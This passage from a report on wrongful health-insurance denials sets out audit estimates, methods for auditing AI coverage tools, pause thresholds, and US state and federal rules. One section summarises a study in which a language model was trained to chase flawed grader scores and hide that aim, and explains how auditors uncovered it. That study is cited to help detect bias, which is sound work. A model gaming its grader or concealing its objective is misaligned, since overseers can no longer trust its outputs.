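| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

At least 17% of nursing-facility denials and at least 13% of rehabilitation-hospital denials were wrongful. These minimums are close even though patients won 95% of nursing-facility appeals and only 43% of rehabilitation-hospital appeals, so the appeal results alone don't show a large difference in the quality of the original decisions.

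Even those lower figures include overturned denials that may not have been wrongful. The patient's doctor may have supplied a document that the first request lacked. KFF also points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial rather than risk losing before the independent reviewer, which would hurt the plan's star ratings.

### The inspector general's reviews

The best published estimate comes from the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare. Its 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, examined denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. HHS OIG randomly selected 250 denied prior authorization requests and 250 denied payments, then excluded 70 ineligible cases. Coding experts checked the remaining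 430 against the rules. In 162 of them, a physician also read the medical record to judge whether the care was necessary.

HHS OIG found that 13% of the denied advance requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payments met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the count for advance requests as 33 of 247. A simple calculation from that count puts the true share between about 9% and 18%, but it ignores how HHS OIG grouped insurers by size.

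Wrongful payment denials mostly came from mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking a document or someone programming the claims software incorrectly. One programming error may have affected 163 other claims. Wrongful denials of requests for advance approval more often reflected a choice, because many insurers had applied internal criteria that Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Insurers also asked for documents that were unnecessary or already in the file. One insurer refused a nursing-facility stay to a patient with bedsores and a skin infection who could stand for only a few minutes, and offered home care instead. It reversed the decision on appeal.

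Of all denied advance requests, 13% were wrongfully denied. Insurers reversed every wrongful advance denial in the sample that someone appealed, but the wrongful denials they had reversed after three months made up only 3% of all denied advance requests. About three-quarters of the wrongful denials still stood.

The insurers' association AHIP replied that plans had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. That is compatible with the audit. If plans deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrongful, they wrongly deny about one request in 150. HHS OIG projected 84,812 such denials a year for these 15 insurers.

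The audit's design probably made the 13% too low. A panel of three physicians decided a case only if the first physician judged the care necessary or wanted to discuss it, so nobody gave a second opinion when the first physician was sure the care was unnecessary. The coding experts also knew that the insurer had denied every case and which rule it had cited. HHS OIG sampled no approvals, so the audit can't show whether insurers erred more often against patients or in their favour. Medicare has since tightened its rules on internal criteria, and the share may have changed.

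In June 2026 HHS OIG published two reports on decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024. The reports compare rates of denial and reversal, so they can't show what share of the denials was wrongful. One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers admission to nursing facilities. Denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. NaviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary, handled half of the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

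This is a reason to look closely at naviHealth, but it does not implicate nH Predict. The patients may have differed. The figures also cover only advance requests, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had already stopped using the tool for those.

For-profit insurers denied 13% of nursing-facility requests, while non-profit insurers denied 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. Medicare pays both a fixed amount per member, so the payment method alone can't explain the gap. Patients who appealed waited an average of six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more (AHCA/NCAL's *ICYMI*).

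HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that those three insurers refused long-term and rehabilitation hospital care more often than most of their peers. The success rate of rehabilitation-hospital appeals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer with the 14% rate could be making better initial decisions or rejecting good appeals.

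CMS also audits plans for compliance with its rules, but HHS OIG notes that it checks samples of denials without calculating how many were wrongful. In 2024 CMS conducted 39 audits, 20 of which focused on new utilization-review requirements, according to Gallagher's *CMS Releases Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025). A dispute over a government contract reduced the number in 2025. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes contractors whose decisions did not always follow Medicare's coverage requirements, and plans that made decisions without considering all the information they had. CMS advised plans not to let reviewers deny necessary care based on "abbreviated summaries of medical records", which is a real risk when a language model writes the summary.

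An insurer's own audit can leave out the main question. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published a review of how its insurance business writes its coverage policies, and reported few faults. Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how staff apply those policies to patients.

### Comparing insurers and types of payer

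Denial rates are a poor way to rank insurers, because an insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most requests. KFF also reports how many requests each insurer receives. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of denials, which ranks insurers differently.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
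| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied three times as large a share of requests as Elevance, but a member of either was about equally likely to have a request denied. Denial rates can also mislead in comparisons with Original Medicare, which denied 22.9% of advance requests in fiscal year 2024 but issued fewer than one denial per 100 people, because it required approval for only a few services with suspected overuse.

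Comparing claims for the same type of service avoids part of this difficulty. In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) analysed 234 million claims from 2019, worth $34 billion at Medicare's prices. They followed each claim through any resubmissions to see whether the insurer eventually paid. The percentages below are shares of spending.

| Claims | Medicare Advantage: first denied / never paid | Commercial insurance | Medicaid plans |
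|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospital | 20.0% / 8.3% | 14.9% / 4.1% | 14.4% / 5.0% |
| Outpatient hospital | 16.5% / 6.0% | 12.6% / 5.9% | 12.7% / 6.5% |
| Doctors and other professionals | 10.5% / 4.1% | 7.8% / 4.2% | 15.1% / 7.4% |

Medicare Advantage was clearly the worst for hospital stays. It initially denied the largest share and reversed the smallest share of those denials, so twice as much spending went unpaid as in commercial insurance. For professionals' claims, it left the smallest share unpaid, slightly less than commercial insurance. For outpatient claims, it initially denied the largest share, but its final unpaid share fell between those of the other two.

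Medicaid plans also receive fixed payments, but they were about as lenient as commercial insurers on first denials of hospital stays and much stricter on claims from professionals, so capitation does not produce a single pattern of denials. Denying a hospital stay saves a plan more money than any other single denial, which fits the incentive, but billing errors also cost a plan the most on hospital stays.

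The study's data didn't show why insurers denied claims and didn't cover post-acute care. Weinreb and Landon also note that the data couldn't capture services that doctors never performed because they expected a denial.

### Running an audit

A plan or regulator that wants its own estimate needs a complete list of decisions to sample from. The list should include refused requests, early terminations, unpaid claims and partial approvals, along with requests that doctors withdrew after a call or a demand for more documents. Partial approvals made up 27% of the Medicare Advantage denials that KFF counted. The plan's own decision log is the best source for this list. AHA quotes a finding that there is no definitive way to identify denied claims in the records of care that plans send to Medicare.

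The log is more useful if it records the reason for each denial in a standard form. Bair proposes that every denial in the WISeR pilot state the coverage rule, the exact part the patient did not meet and the evidence that was missing. Each denial would also state whether the problem was missing documents, lack of medical need or another treatment the patient had to try first. An auditor could then draw separate samples for each reason, service, contractor and software version. If the samples over-represent some groups, the auditor has to weight the results to reflect all denials.

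The clinicians should be blinded in the same way as those who label training records, so someone should first remove the price, the model's output and any sign of a decision or appeal. The sample should also include approvals, because a clinician who receives only denials knows what the plan decided in every case. For each case, the clinician should answer whether the documents the plan had at the time met the criteria and whether the patient's full record did. The first answer shows whether the plan decided correctly. The second shows whether the patient qualified for care that she did not get, even if her doctor left out the decisive note.

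Two clinicians should judge each record separately, because their disagreement can add more uncertainty to the estimated rate of wrongful denials than the sample size does. If each finds that 40 of 200 denied patients met the criteria, but they agree on only 25, the rate is 12.5% counting patients both identified and 27.5% counting patients at least one identified.

The two clinicians agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%, but they would agree on 68% by chance if each picked 40 patients at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. A third clinician should decide the disputed cases, and the auditor should publish both percentages. A low kappa may also mean that the criteria are too vague to apply consistently.

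Auditing approvals as well as denials shows whether more of a plan's errors favour patients or the insurer. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests and denies 77, the national average rate. If 13% of the denials and 5% of the approvals are wrong, the plan has wrongly denied 10 requests and wrongly approved 46. Most of these errors favoured patients, but the auditor should still report the 10 wrongful denials separately, since the 46 unnecessary approvals do nothing for the patients who went without care. If the plan then introduces new software and wrongful denials rise to 20 while wrongful approvals fall to 20, total errors drop from 56 to 40, and a plan that reports only accuracy would call this an improvement even though wrongful denials had doubled.

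An average denial rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Part of the gap may be justified, because some residents already get the help they need and the home may earn more once a plan pays for skilled care. Auditors can tell how much is justified only by checking the residents' records.

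Patients of safety-net providers, who treat many people with low incomes, are another group to check. Weinreb and Landon found that insurers initially denied 18.3% of spending on hospital stays at safety-net hospitals and 14.7% at other hospitals. They could not tell whether weaker billing departments, less bargaining power or less valuable care explained the difference.

Comparing error rates between subgroups requires large samples. With 200 denials in each of two groups and an error rate near 13%, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of groups can expect about one difference to look significant even if no real differences exist, so she should choose the most important comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result with new cases.

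Finally, the auditor should find out what happened to the patients. For nursing-facility care, that means readmissions and deaths within 90 days, and whether the patient can walk, wash and dress. Insurance records contain readmissions and deaths, but someone has to call or visit the patient to learn whether they can do these daily tasks. A simple comparison of denied and approved patients is misleading, because a plan that reviews well will deny the healthier ones.

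If a plan assigns cases to reviewers in order of arrival, an auditor can use differences between reviewers to estimate whether denials harm patients. Suppose strict reviewers deny 20% of requests and lenient ones 10%, and 17% of the strict reviewers' patients return to hospital compared with 16% of the others. The two groups of patients should be similar, so the ten extra denials per 100 requests probably caused the one extra readmission. That rate applies to requests that a strict reviewer would deny and a lenient one would approve. The auditor would need more than 10,000 requests in each group to rule out chance, so the method is practical only for large insurers.

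### Finding care that nobody offered

An audit of denials misses patients whose doctors never made a request. To look for them, an auditor can compare patients with the same condition at the same hospital under different payment arrangements, and count both what their clinicians recommended and what the payer approved.

Suppose a hospital's staff request a nursing facility for 75 of every 100 Original Medicare patients with a broken hip, but for 60 of every 100 similar plan members. The plan refuses 12% of the requests, so about 53 members are admitted. The gap between the two groups is about 22 patients per 100. Refusals account for about seven of them, and staff never made a request for the other 15.

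Those 15 did not necessarily need the care, because some Original Medicare stays are probably unnecessary and the plan members may have been healthier or had more help at home. The auditor should match patients on age, diagnoses and mobility before discharge, then have clinicians read a sample of the records without knowing who paid. Changes in coverage, as in the study of Ohio's retirees, provide better evidence than matching alone.

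A hospital can make the comparison much easier by having the therapist record a recommendation before anyone checks the patient's insurance. If the therapist writes "nursing facility" on Monday and the planner arranges home care on Tuesday, the record shows that the plan changed. The planner may have learned that the patient's daughter could stay with her, or may have expected the insurer to refuse.

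The number of requests per member is weak evidence. UnitedHealth's 1.0 requests per member may be low because it requires approval for fewer services, exempts more doctors or discourages requests. KFF lists these, along with members' health, as possible reasons for differences between insurers.

### Changing only the payer

Audits of decisions can show that a review process is wrong too often, but not whether money influenced the model. To test for that influence, an auditor can submit the same patient record twice, changing only a financial detail. The same coverage criteria apply to the woman with the broken hip in Original Medicare and in a private plan, so the model should give the same answer whoever pays.

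| What changes | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Original Medicare | A capitated plan |
| Reviewer's contract | Flat fee per request | 20% of savings |
| Instruction | Apply the attached criteria | The same, plus a request to look for savings |
| Owner of the facility | The insurer's parent company | A competitor |
| Price of ten more days | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Person asking | The patient's doctor | The plan's reviewer |

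Suppose the auditor submits the same 400 records under a flat-fee contract and then under a savings-share contract. The model approves 280 under the flat fee and 256 under the savings share, and refers the rest to a clinician. Thirty records change from approval to referral, and six change the other way. Approvals fall by six percentage points, with a 95% interval of about three to nine. If the contract had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests.

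The coverage criteria must stay the same in both copies. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* named the insurer in its prompts but withheld the insurer's particular grounds for refusal. The models often addressed those grounds anyway, so they had evidently learned something about insurers' practices in training. If an auditor changes only the insurer's name, the model may apply what it learned in training about that insurer's policy. That would be a fault in a tool instructed to follow the attached criteria, but a different fault from favouring whoever profits from a denial. Attaching the criteria and also testing invented insurers' names helps to separate the two.

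The records should also look the way they do in normal use. If the deployed system never receives the contract, adding its terms tests a situation that doesn't arise, and the auditor learns more by changing the membership number or facility name. The audit should cover the whole workflow too. In *CHI-Bench*'s simulated insurer, a nurse reviewer can approve a request, pass it to a physician or hold it for more information. A savings instruction might increase the number of requests on hold without changing final denials.

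*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an experiment on how language models choose physicians for patients, is a good template for the statistics. It used the same 3,024 sets of choices for every model and fixed its analysis plan before examining the main data. It repeated some trials five times, which shows how often a model changes its answer when nothing else has changed. The plan also set equivalence bounds, the largest differences small enough to ignore. Without them, an auditor who tries 20 records and sees no change might conclude that the model is unaffected when the test was too small to detect an effect.

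Several experiments have varied the patient's insurance or income in case descriptions given to a model. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They added one phrase at a time to otherwise identical cases, for example that the child was uninsured, came from a low-income area or arrived at a busy time. They told the models to ignore such facts. One general-purpose model still changed its rating in 16% of comparisons, and a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so in 5%. Larger models and models built for medicine did not consistently change their ratings less often.

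Those percentages combine all the added phrases, so they don't measure the effect of insurance alone. They also compare cases with an added phrase to cases without one, and any extra sentence might change a model's answer. A coverage audit should therefore compare two payers with each other. The experiment does show that telling a model to ignore insurance is not enough. It also counted ratings that became more urgent separately from those that became less urgent. That is worth copying, because it helps distinguish an unreliable model, whose decisions change equally often in both directions, from one whose decisions shift mostly towards refusal and save the payer money.

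In an earlier experiment that Aljohani and colleagues summarise, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations varied with race, housing and income in ways the medical facts did not support. The models suggested advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

A model's answer can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented the same mental health cases to 41 models, with the question coming from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. The recommendations differed, and many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's opinion but gave relatives and patients simpler, more cautious advice. A model might also give an insurer's reviewer a different answer than it gives a patient's doctor.

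None of these experiments included an instruction to save money or a change to the reviewer's contract. They make it plausible that such details would affect coverage reviews, but an auditor has to measure the effect on the actual tool.

### Looking for a hidden objective

A model can pass all these swap tests and still be biased towards denial. If a developer trained it on decisions from a plan that denied too much, it may be equally strict with every payer. The auditor should also compare the model's answers with the independent clinicians' judgements. If the model refers 60 of 200 patients who clearly qualify, regardless of the payer named in the record, the problem is its training or its threshold.

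AI safety research offers some guidance on finding the source. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, even where the grading was flawed, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

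The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. An auditor with the same access to a coverage model could look for training labels that mark unappealed denials as correct. She could also give the grading software a sound approval and an unsound denial for the same patient and see which scores higher.

Outside auditors of coverage tools are more often in the fourth team's position. In the UnitedHealth case, for example, the company may withhold nH Predict's source code and data. A buyer can avoid this by writing access to the training data, labels and grading rules into the contract, before it has any reason to suspect a problem.

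The experiment is only partly comparable. It involved one model with one artificial aim, and the teams knew there was something to look for. A slight preference for denial, spread over thousands of labels, could be harder to recognise than a deliberate aim. Managers might also create that preference outside the model, by raising the threshold for automatic approval. A search that finds no hidden objective is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a low rate of wrongful denials in a random sample.

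### When to pause the tool

Before a plan sees any test results, it should decide which ones would make it stop using the model. Otherwise, managers who benefit from the savings can keep delaying that decision by asking for another study. The numbers below are proposals, and a plan's clinicians should set stricter ones for services where a delay could be dangerous.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
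| The whole 95% interval for wrongful denials is above 5% | Pause the tool for that service |
| The interval includes 5% | Enlarge the sample within a month |
| A financial detail shifts approvals by more than two percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Pause the tool for every service |
| Wrongful denials in one group of patients exceed the rate in others by more than chance can explain | Pause the tool for that group |
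| A wrongful denial that the tool influenced contributes to a death or serious injury | Pause the tool for that service the same day |
| Someone changed the model or threshold without logging it | Restore the last approved version and recheck the decisions made since |
| Patients win more than 90% of at least 50 appeals for one service | Audit the denials that nobody appealed |

In the example at the start, 26 wrongful denials in a sample of 200 would trigger a pause, because the lower end of the interval is 8%. The 15 insurers in the 2022 audit, taken as a group, would also have failed this test. With a sample of 50, the same 13% error rate would give an interval of about 4% to 22%, so the plan would have to enlarge the sample first. Without this requirement, a plan could avoid a pause by keeping its audits small.

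A high success rate on appeal leads to an audit rather than a pause because the insurer may have reversed correct denials for its own reasons. The 95% success rate for nursing facilities would trigger an audit.

During a pause, the software can keep approving requests if checks of its approvals are satisfactory. Clinicians decide everything else from the medical notes, without the model's summaries or referrals, and coverage continues for patients already in a facility. This will cost the plan money and may slow some decisions, so the plan should arrange for extra reviewers in advance. It should also re-review the denials that the faulty version influenced, starting with patients who still need the care, and reimburse patients who had to buy covered care themselves. A clinician whose pay does not depend on savings should decide when to restart the tool, after a new random sample has met the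 standard.

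## Rules that limit automated denial, and their gaps

A plan can choose to run audits like these, but few US rules require them. As of December 2026, the rules on automated denials mostly govern which criteria a plan applies and who must make the decision. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) found few federal standards specific to AI, so a patient's protection depends heavily on her type of insurance.

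| Patient's coverage | Main rule on automated denials | Do state AI laws apply? | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The 2023 coverage rule and 2024 guidance | Generally not | CMS |
| Medicaid managed care | A person with appropriate expertise must make each denial; nothing specific to AI | Sometimes, by statute or through the state's contract with the plan | The state and CMS |
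| Insurance that a person or employer buys from an insurer | State law, plus federal appeal rights | Yes, in states that have them | State insurance regulators |
| An employer's plan that pays its own claims | "Full and fair" review and fiduciary duties under ERISA | Generally not | The Department of Labor, and members who sue |

### Medicare Advantage

Since January 2024, the 2023 rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to follow Original Medicare's coverage criteria, except where those criteria are not fully established. CMS applied the rule to software in a 2024 memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. An algorithm may assist with a decision, but the plan must base the decision on the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A tool that bases decisions on a larger data set instead of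 the patient's own information breaks the rule.

Under the memo, a plan may predict that the woman with the broken hip will stay 16 days, but it may not end her coverage just because day 16 has arrived. It may issue the notice only after reassessing her, and only if she no longer meets the criteria. If she appeals, the plan must prove that ending coverage was correct. If her doctor has ordered a nursing facility and she meets the criteria for one, the plan may offer home care as an alternative but may not require it.

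Plans also may not use AI to change their published criteria over time. A professional with relevant expertise must review every denial for lack of medical necessity. Once a plan has approved care in advance, it can't refuse payment for lack of medical necessity unless it has good cause or evidence of fraud.

These rules restrict the reasons for a denial but let a plan use a forecast to decide when to reassess a patient. UnitedHealth describes naviHealth's use of nH Predict this way. More frequent reviews give a plan more chances to end coverage by mistake. The memo also doesn't mention staff targets, approval thresholds or contractors' pay. It is guidance interpreting the 2023 rule, so a plan could challenge CMS's interpretation in court.

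CMS can send warnings, require corrective action plans, impose fines or stop a plan from enrolling members. It expected its 2024 audits to cover plans with about 88% of members, and it used physicians to check denied requests. These audits don't estimate how many denials are wrongful, so a clean result doesn't show that a plan's wrongful denial rate is low.

In November 2024, CMS (2024) proposed further guardrails for AI and clearer limits on plans' internal criteria. The Trump administration did not finalise the AI provisions, which KFF describes as addressing bias and discrimination. The following year's proposal, CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposed Rule* (2025), focused on quality ratings and enrolment. Civil rights law still prohibits discrimination, and under the 2024 memo, plans should check a tool for bias before using it. But rules against bias would do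 little about a tool that wrongly denied care to every group at the same rate.

### The first public figures

A separate 2024 regulation required insurers to post 2025 prior authorization figures for their Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, and federal Affordable Care Act marketplace plans by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from 14 large insurers. The table covers standard (non-urgent) requests.

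| Market | Requests denied | Range among insurers | Appealed denials that insurers or reviewers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5% to 17% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 2% to 23% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 3% to 25% | 43% |

The increase in KFF's Medicare Advantage denial rate, from 7.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, does not show that plans became stricter. Insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received, so KFF weighted the 2025 rates by membership. Suppose two insurers each have 100 members. One receives 100 requests and denies 12.8%, and the other receives 300 and denies 4.2%. The average denial rate is 8.5% when weighted by members and about 6.4% when weighted by requests.

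The overturn rates are also hard to compare. KFF notes that only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer, which may lead its plans to examine appeals more carefully. The lower overturn rates elsewhere therefore don't show that the original denials were better.

The median wait for a standard request was about one day in all three markets, but insurers don't have to report how much longer the slower half of requests took. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans have had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14.

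The figures omit the type of service, the reason for each decision and any use of AI. A plan could refuse half of all requests for rehabilitation hospitals, and thousands of routine approvals would obscure the pattern. A nursing-facility stay that the plan approved and then cut short would probably count as an approval. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have received none. KFF could not find marketplace figures for CVS.

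CMS has proposed requiring reports to include the number of requests behind each percentage, the number of denials upheld on appeal, and separate figures for drugs. It would not require figures by type of service. For Medicare Advantage, CMS has announced a voluntary pilot that collects more detailed data, and the administration has indicated that it wants to make such reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

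### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, and to companies that review care for them. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

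Other states followed, and nine had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. An October list, *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026), is longer but covers healthcare AI more broadly, including patient consent. The table compares nine states and draws mainly on KFF and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). For Arizona, it uses *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026). A dash means that these summaries mention no such provision, though another law in the state may contain one. "General" means that regulators rely on their ordinary powers to penalise insurers.

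| State and law | Limit on relying on AI | Clinician's role | Disclosure | Audit access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (in force January 2025) | AI may not deny, delay or modify care for medical necessity | Makes the decision | In written review policies | Regulators may inspect the tool | General; a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Software may not make a denial, even partly | — | — | Regulator may inspect at any time | General, up to $25,000 per violation |
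| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | No sole reliance on another source | Reviews independently before a denial | — | — | General |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) and HB 1563 (June 2026) | Must account for the patient's own circumstances | — | Quarterly count of denials, by service and use of AI | Regulator may investigate a sharp rise in denials | General |
| Indiana HB 1271 (July 2026) | AI may not be the sole basis for cutting a claim's payment level | Reviews the medical record | — | — | General |
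| Alabama SB 63 (October 2026) | No reliance on group data | — | Annual certification to the state | — | General |
| Washington SB 5395 (2026) | No sole reliance to deny, delay or limit care | Makes the denial | Number of denials made with AI's help | — | General |
| Utah SB 319 (January 2027) | AI may not dictate a denial | Uses independent judgement | To the state, providers and members | — | General |
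| Georgia SB 544 (January 2027) | No denial by AI alone | Reviews and approves the denial | — | — | General |

A ban on sole reliance is easy to satisfy on paper, because an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a batch of denials in a few seconds has taken part in each decision. Texas and Utah use stricter wording, but without records of what the clinician opened and when, a regulator still can't tell independent judgement from agreement with the software.

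The laws also leave out many denials. KFF notes that almost all of them concern judgements of medical necessity, so they may not cover refusals based on a plan's exclusion of a service. Several apply only to prior authorization, so they would not cover a plan's decision to end a stay early. None of the provisions in the table restricts who may raise the score a request needs for automatic approval, the setting that former EviCore employees called "the dial".

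California and Alabama require periodic checks of accuracy, but a model can become more accurate overall while wrongly denying more care. Maryland's quarterly reports are more useful because, if denials of one service jump after a software change, the regulator knows which records to sample. The regulator can't tell from the count how many denials were wrong.

Regulators can also ask insurers about their use of AI without a new statute. At least 25 states, possibly including some in the table, have issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin confirms that existing insurance law covers AI and that regulators may ask insurers for test results and audits. The association's survey of 93 insurers in 16 states found that 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose.

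### Where federal law blocks the states

Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state law on the same subject, which is why most of the Lokken claims failed. So California's SB 1120 generally does not protect patients in Medicare Advantage plans.

ERISA has a similar effect on many employer plans. It overrides state laws that relate to employee benefits but lets states regulate insurance, so a state can regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. It generally can't regulate a self-funded plan, in which the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. The same insurer could use the same software to review requests under both kinds of plan, but state law would protect only the people whose employer bought a policy.

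Federal law gives members of employer health plans a right to "full and fair" review, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means for AI. KFF describes a case in which the department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging each one. The company settled, and a fund compensated members. The case shows that the department can apply the general standard to automated denials, although a settlement sets no precedent.

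A state can also set rules for the health plans it buys for its employees. In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on insurers' use of AI in those plans (Golvala (2026), in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). ERISA does not cover government employers' plans, so it is not an obstacle to such rules, but they help only people in those plans.

The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws further. Republicans in Congress tried but failed to include a ten-year ban on these laws in the 2025 budget law. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override a state statute by itself, though the threat of a lawsuit still pressures states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block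 state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still passing AI laws.

Two drafts in Congress, neither enacted as of early December 2026, could affect state coverage rules differently. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Laws like SB 1120 regulate how insurers use AI, so they would probably survive. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's September 2026 article *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and its effect on insurance would depend on the exceptions. The administration's framework would preserve general state laws against fraud and consumer harm.

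### Limits on incentive pay

A few older rules limit how much a person can gain from coverage decisions. Under Medicare Advantage rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a plan may not pay a doctor or medical group to limit necessary care for a particular patient, but it may reward lower spending overall. If a group could lose more than 25% of its potential payments because of care it refers elsewhere, the plan must make sure the group has stop-loss insurance, which covers losses above a set amount.

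One permitted form of stop-loss covers 90% of a group's referral losses above 25% of its potential payments. If a group's potential payments are $1 million and its referral losses reach $600,000, it bears the first $250,000 and 10% of the remaining $350,000, or $285,000 in all. This protects the group from ruinous losses and weakens its incentive to refuse expensive care once its losses pass the 25% threshold. Below that threshold, avoiding a $5,000 stay still saves the group the full $5,000.

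The stop-loss requirement does not apply to groups with more than 25,000 patients in the arrangement. Large groups can absorb a year of high costs more easily, but their doctors may still have a reason to withhold care if the group ties individual bonuses to spending. The rule covers only doctors and medical groups, so it does not limit a plan's contract to share savings with a separate review company.

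Federal rules for most private health plans, including self-funded ones, bar plans from hiring, paying or promoting reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. The rules don't clearly cover speed targets, which can have the same effect if overturning a proposed denial takes longer than signing it. State bans in Kansas, South Dakota and California go further by restricting payments to companies based on savings, but the plan itself can still gain financially from denials. The state bans also haven't stopped Medicare from paying the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert, under a pilot whose legal status is in dispute.

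### Fines large enough to matter

To remove the gain from a wrongful denial, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal that gain. In the earlier example the payer gained $4,500 per denial after appeals. If regulators detect 2% of wrongful denials, the fine has to be:

$4,500 ÷ 0.02 = $225,000

At a 20% detection rate, a $22,500 fine would be enough. With Texas's $25,000 maximum, regulators would have to detect at least 18% of wrongful denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines. It also reports that Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have given regulators more direct access to denial records, a useful complement to fines.

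A $225,000 fine over $5,000 of care would probably face a legal challenge as disproportionate. Regulators could collect the same total by charging a smaller amount for each estimated error, as a plan can with its vendor. Suppose a plan issues 60,000 denials, of which 13% are wrongful. An audit of 2% of the denials would find about 156 errors, and fines of $225,000 each would total $35.1 million. Charging $4,500 for each of the estimated 7,800 wrongful denials would raise the same amount. Charging for estimated errors requires a larger audit sample, because a small one would leave the total open to dispute.

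Heavy fines probably wouldn't make insurers approve everything if regulators judge the cases correctly. For a denial with a 10% chance of being wrongful, the expected fine is 10% × 2% × $225,000 = $450, so the plan still has a strong reason to refuse care that very probably doesn't qualify. Insurers' fear of having to approve everything would be justified if auditors often mistook correct denials for wrongful ones.

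### Changing the payment

Medicare could reduce a plan's gain from refusing care instead of penalising it. Under shared risk within limits, a plan would keep half of any saving against a target and repay half of any spending above it, up to a cap in each direction. Refusing the ten days in a nursing facility would then save the plan $2,500 instead of $5,000. But the plan would also bear only half of any later hospital bill, so sharing risk would reduce the incentive to refuse care but not reverse it.

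Sharing works better alongside a penalty that the plan must pay in full. For example, if a patient is certain to need the ten days, refusing them might cost the plan $2,000 in later medical care and an expected fine of $2,000.

| | Full capitation | Half shared with Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by refusing | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Later medical costs | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected fine | $2,000 | $2,000 |
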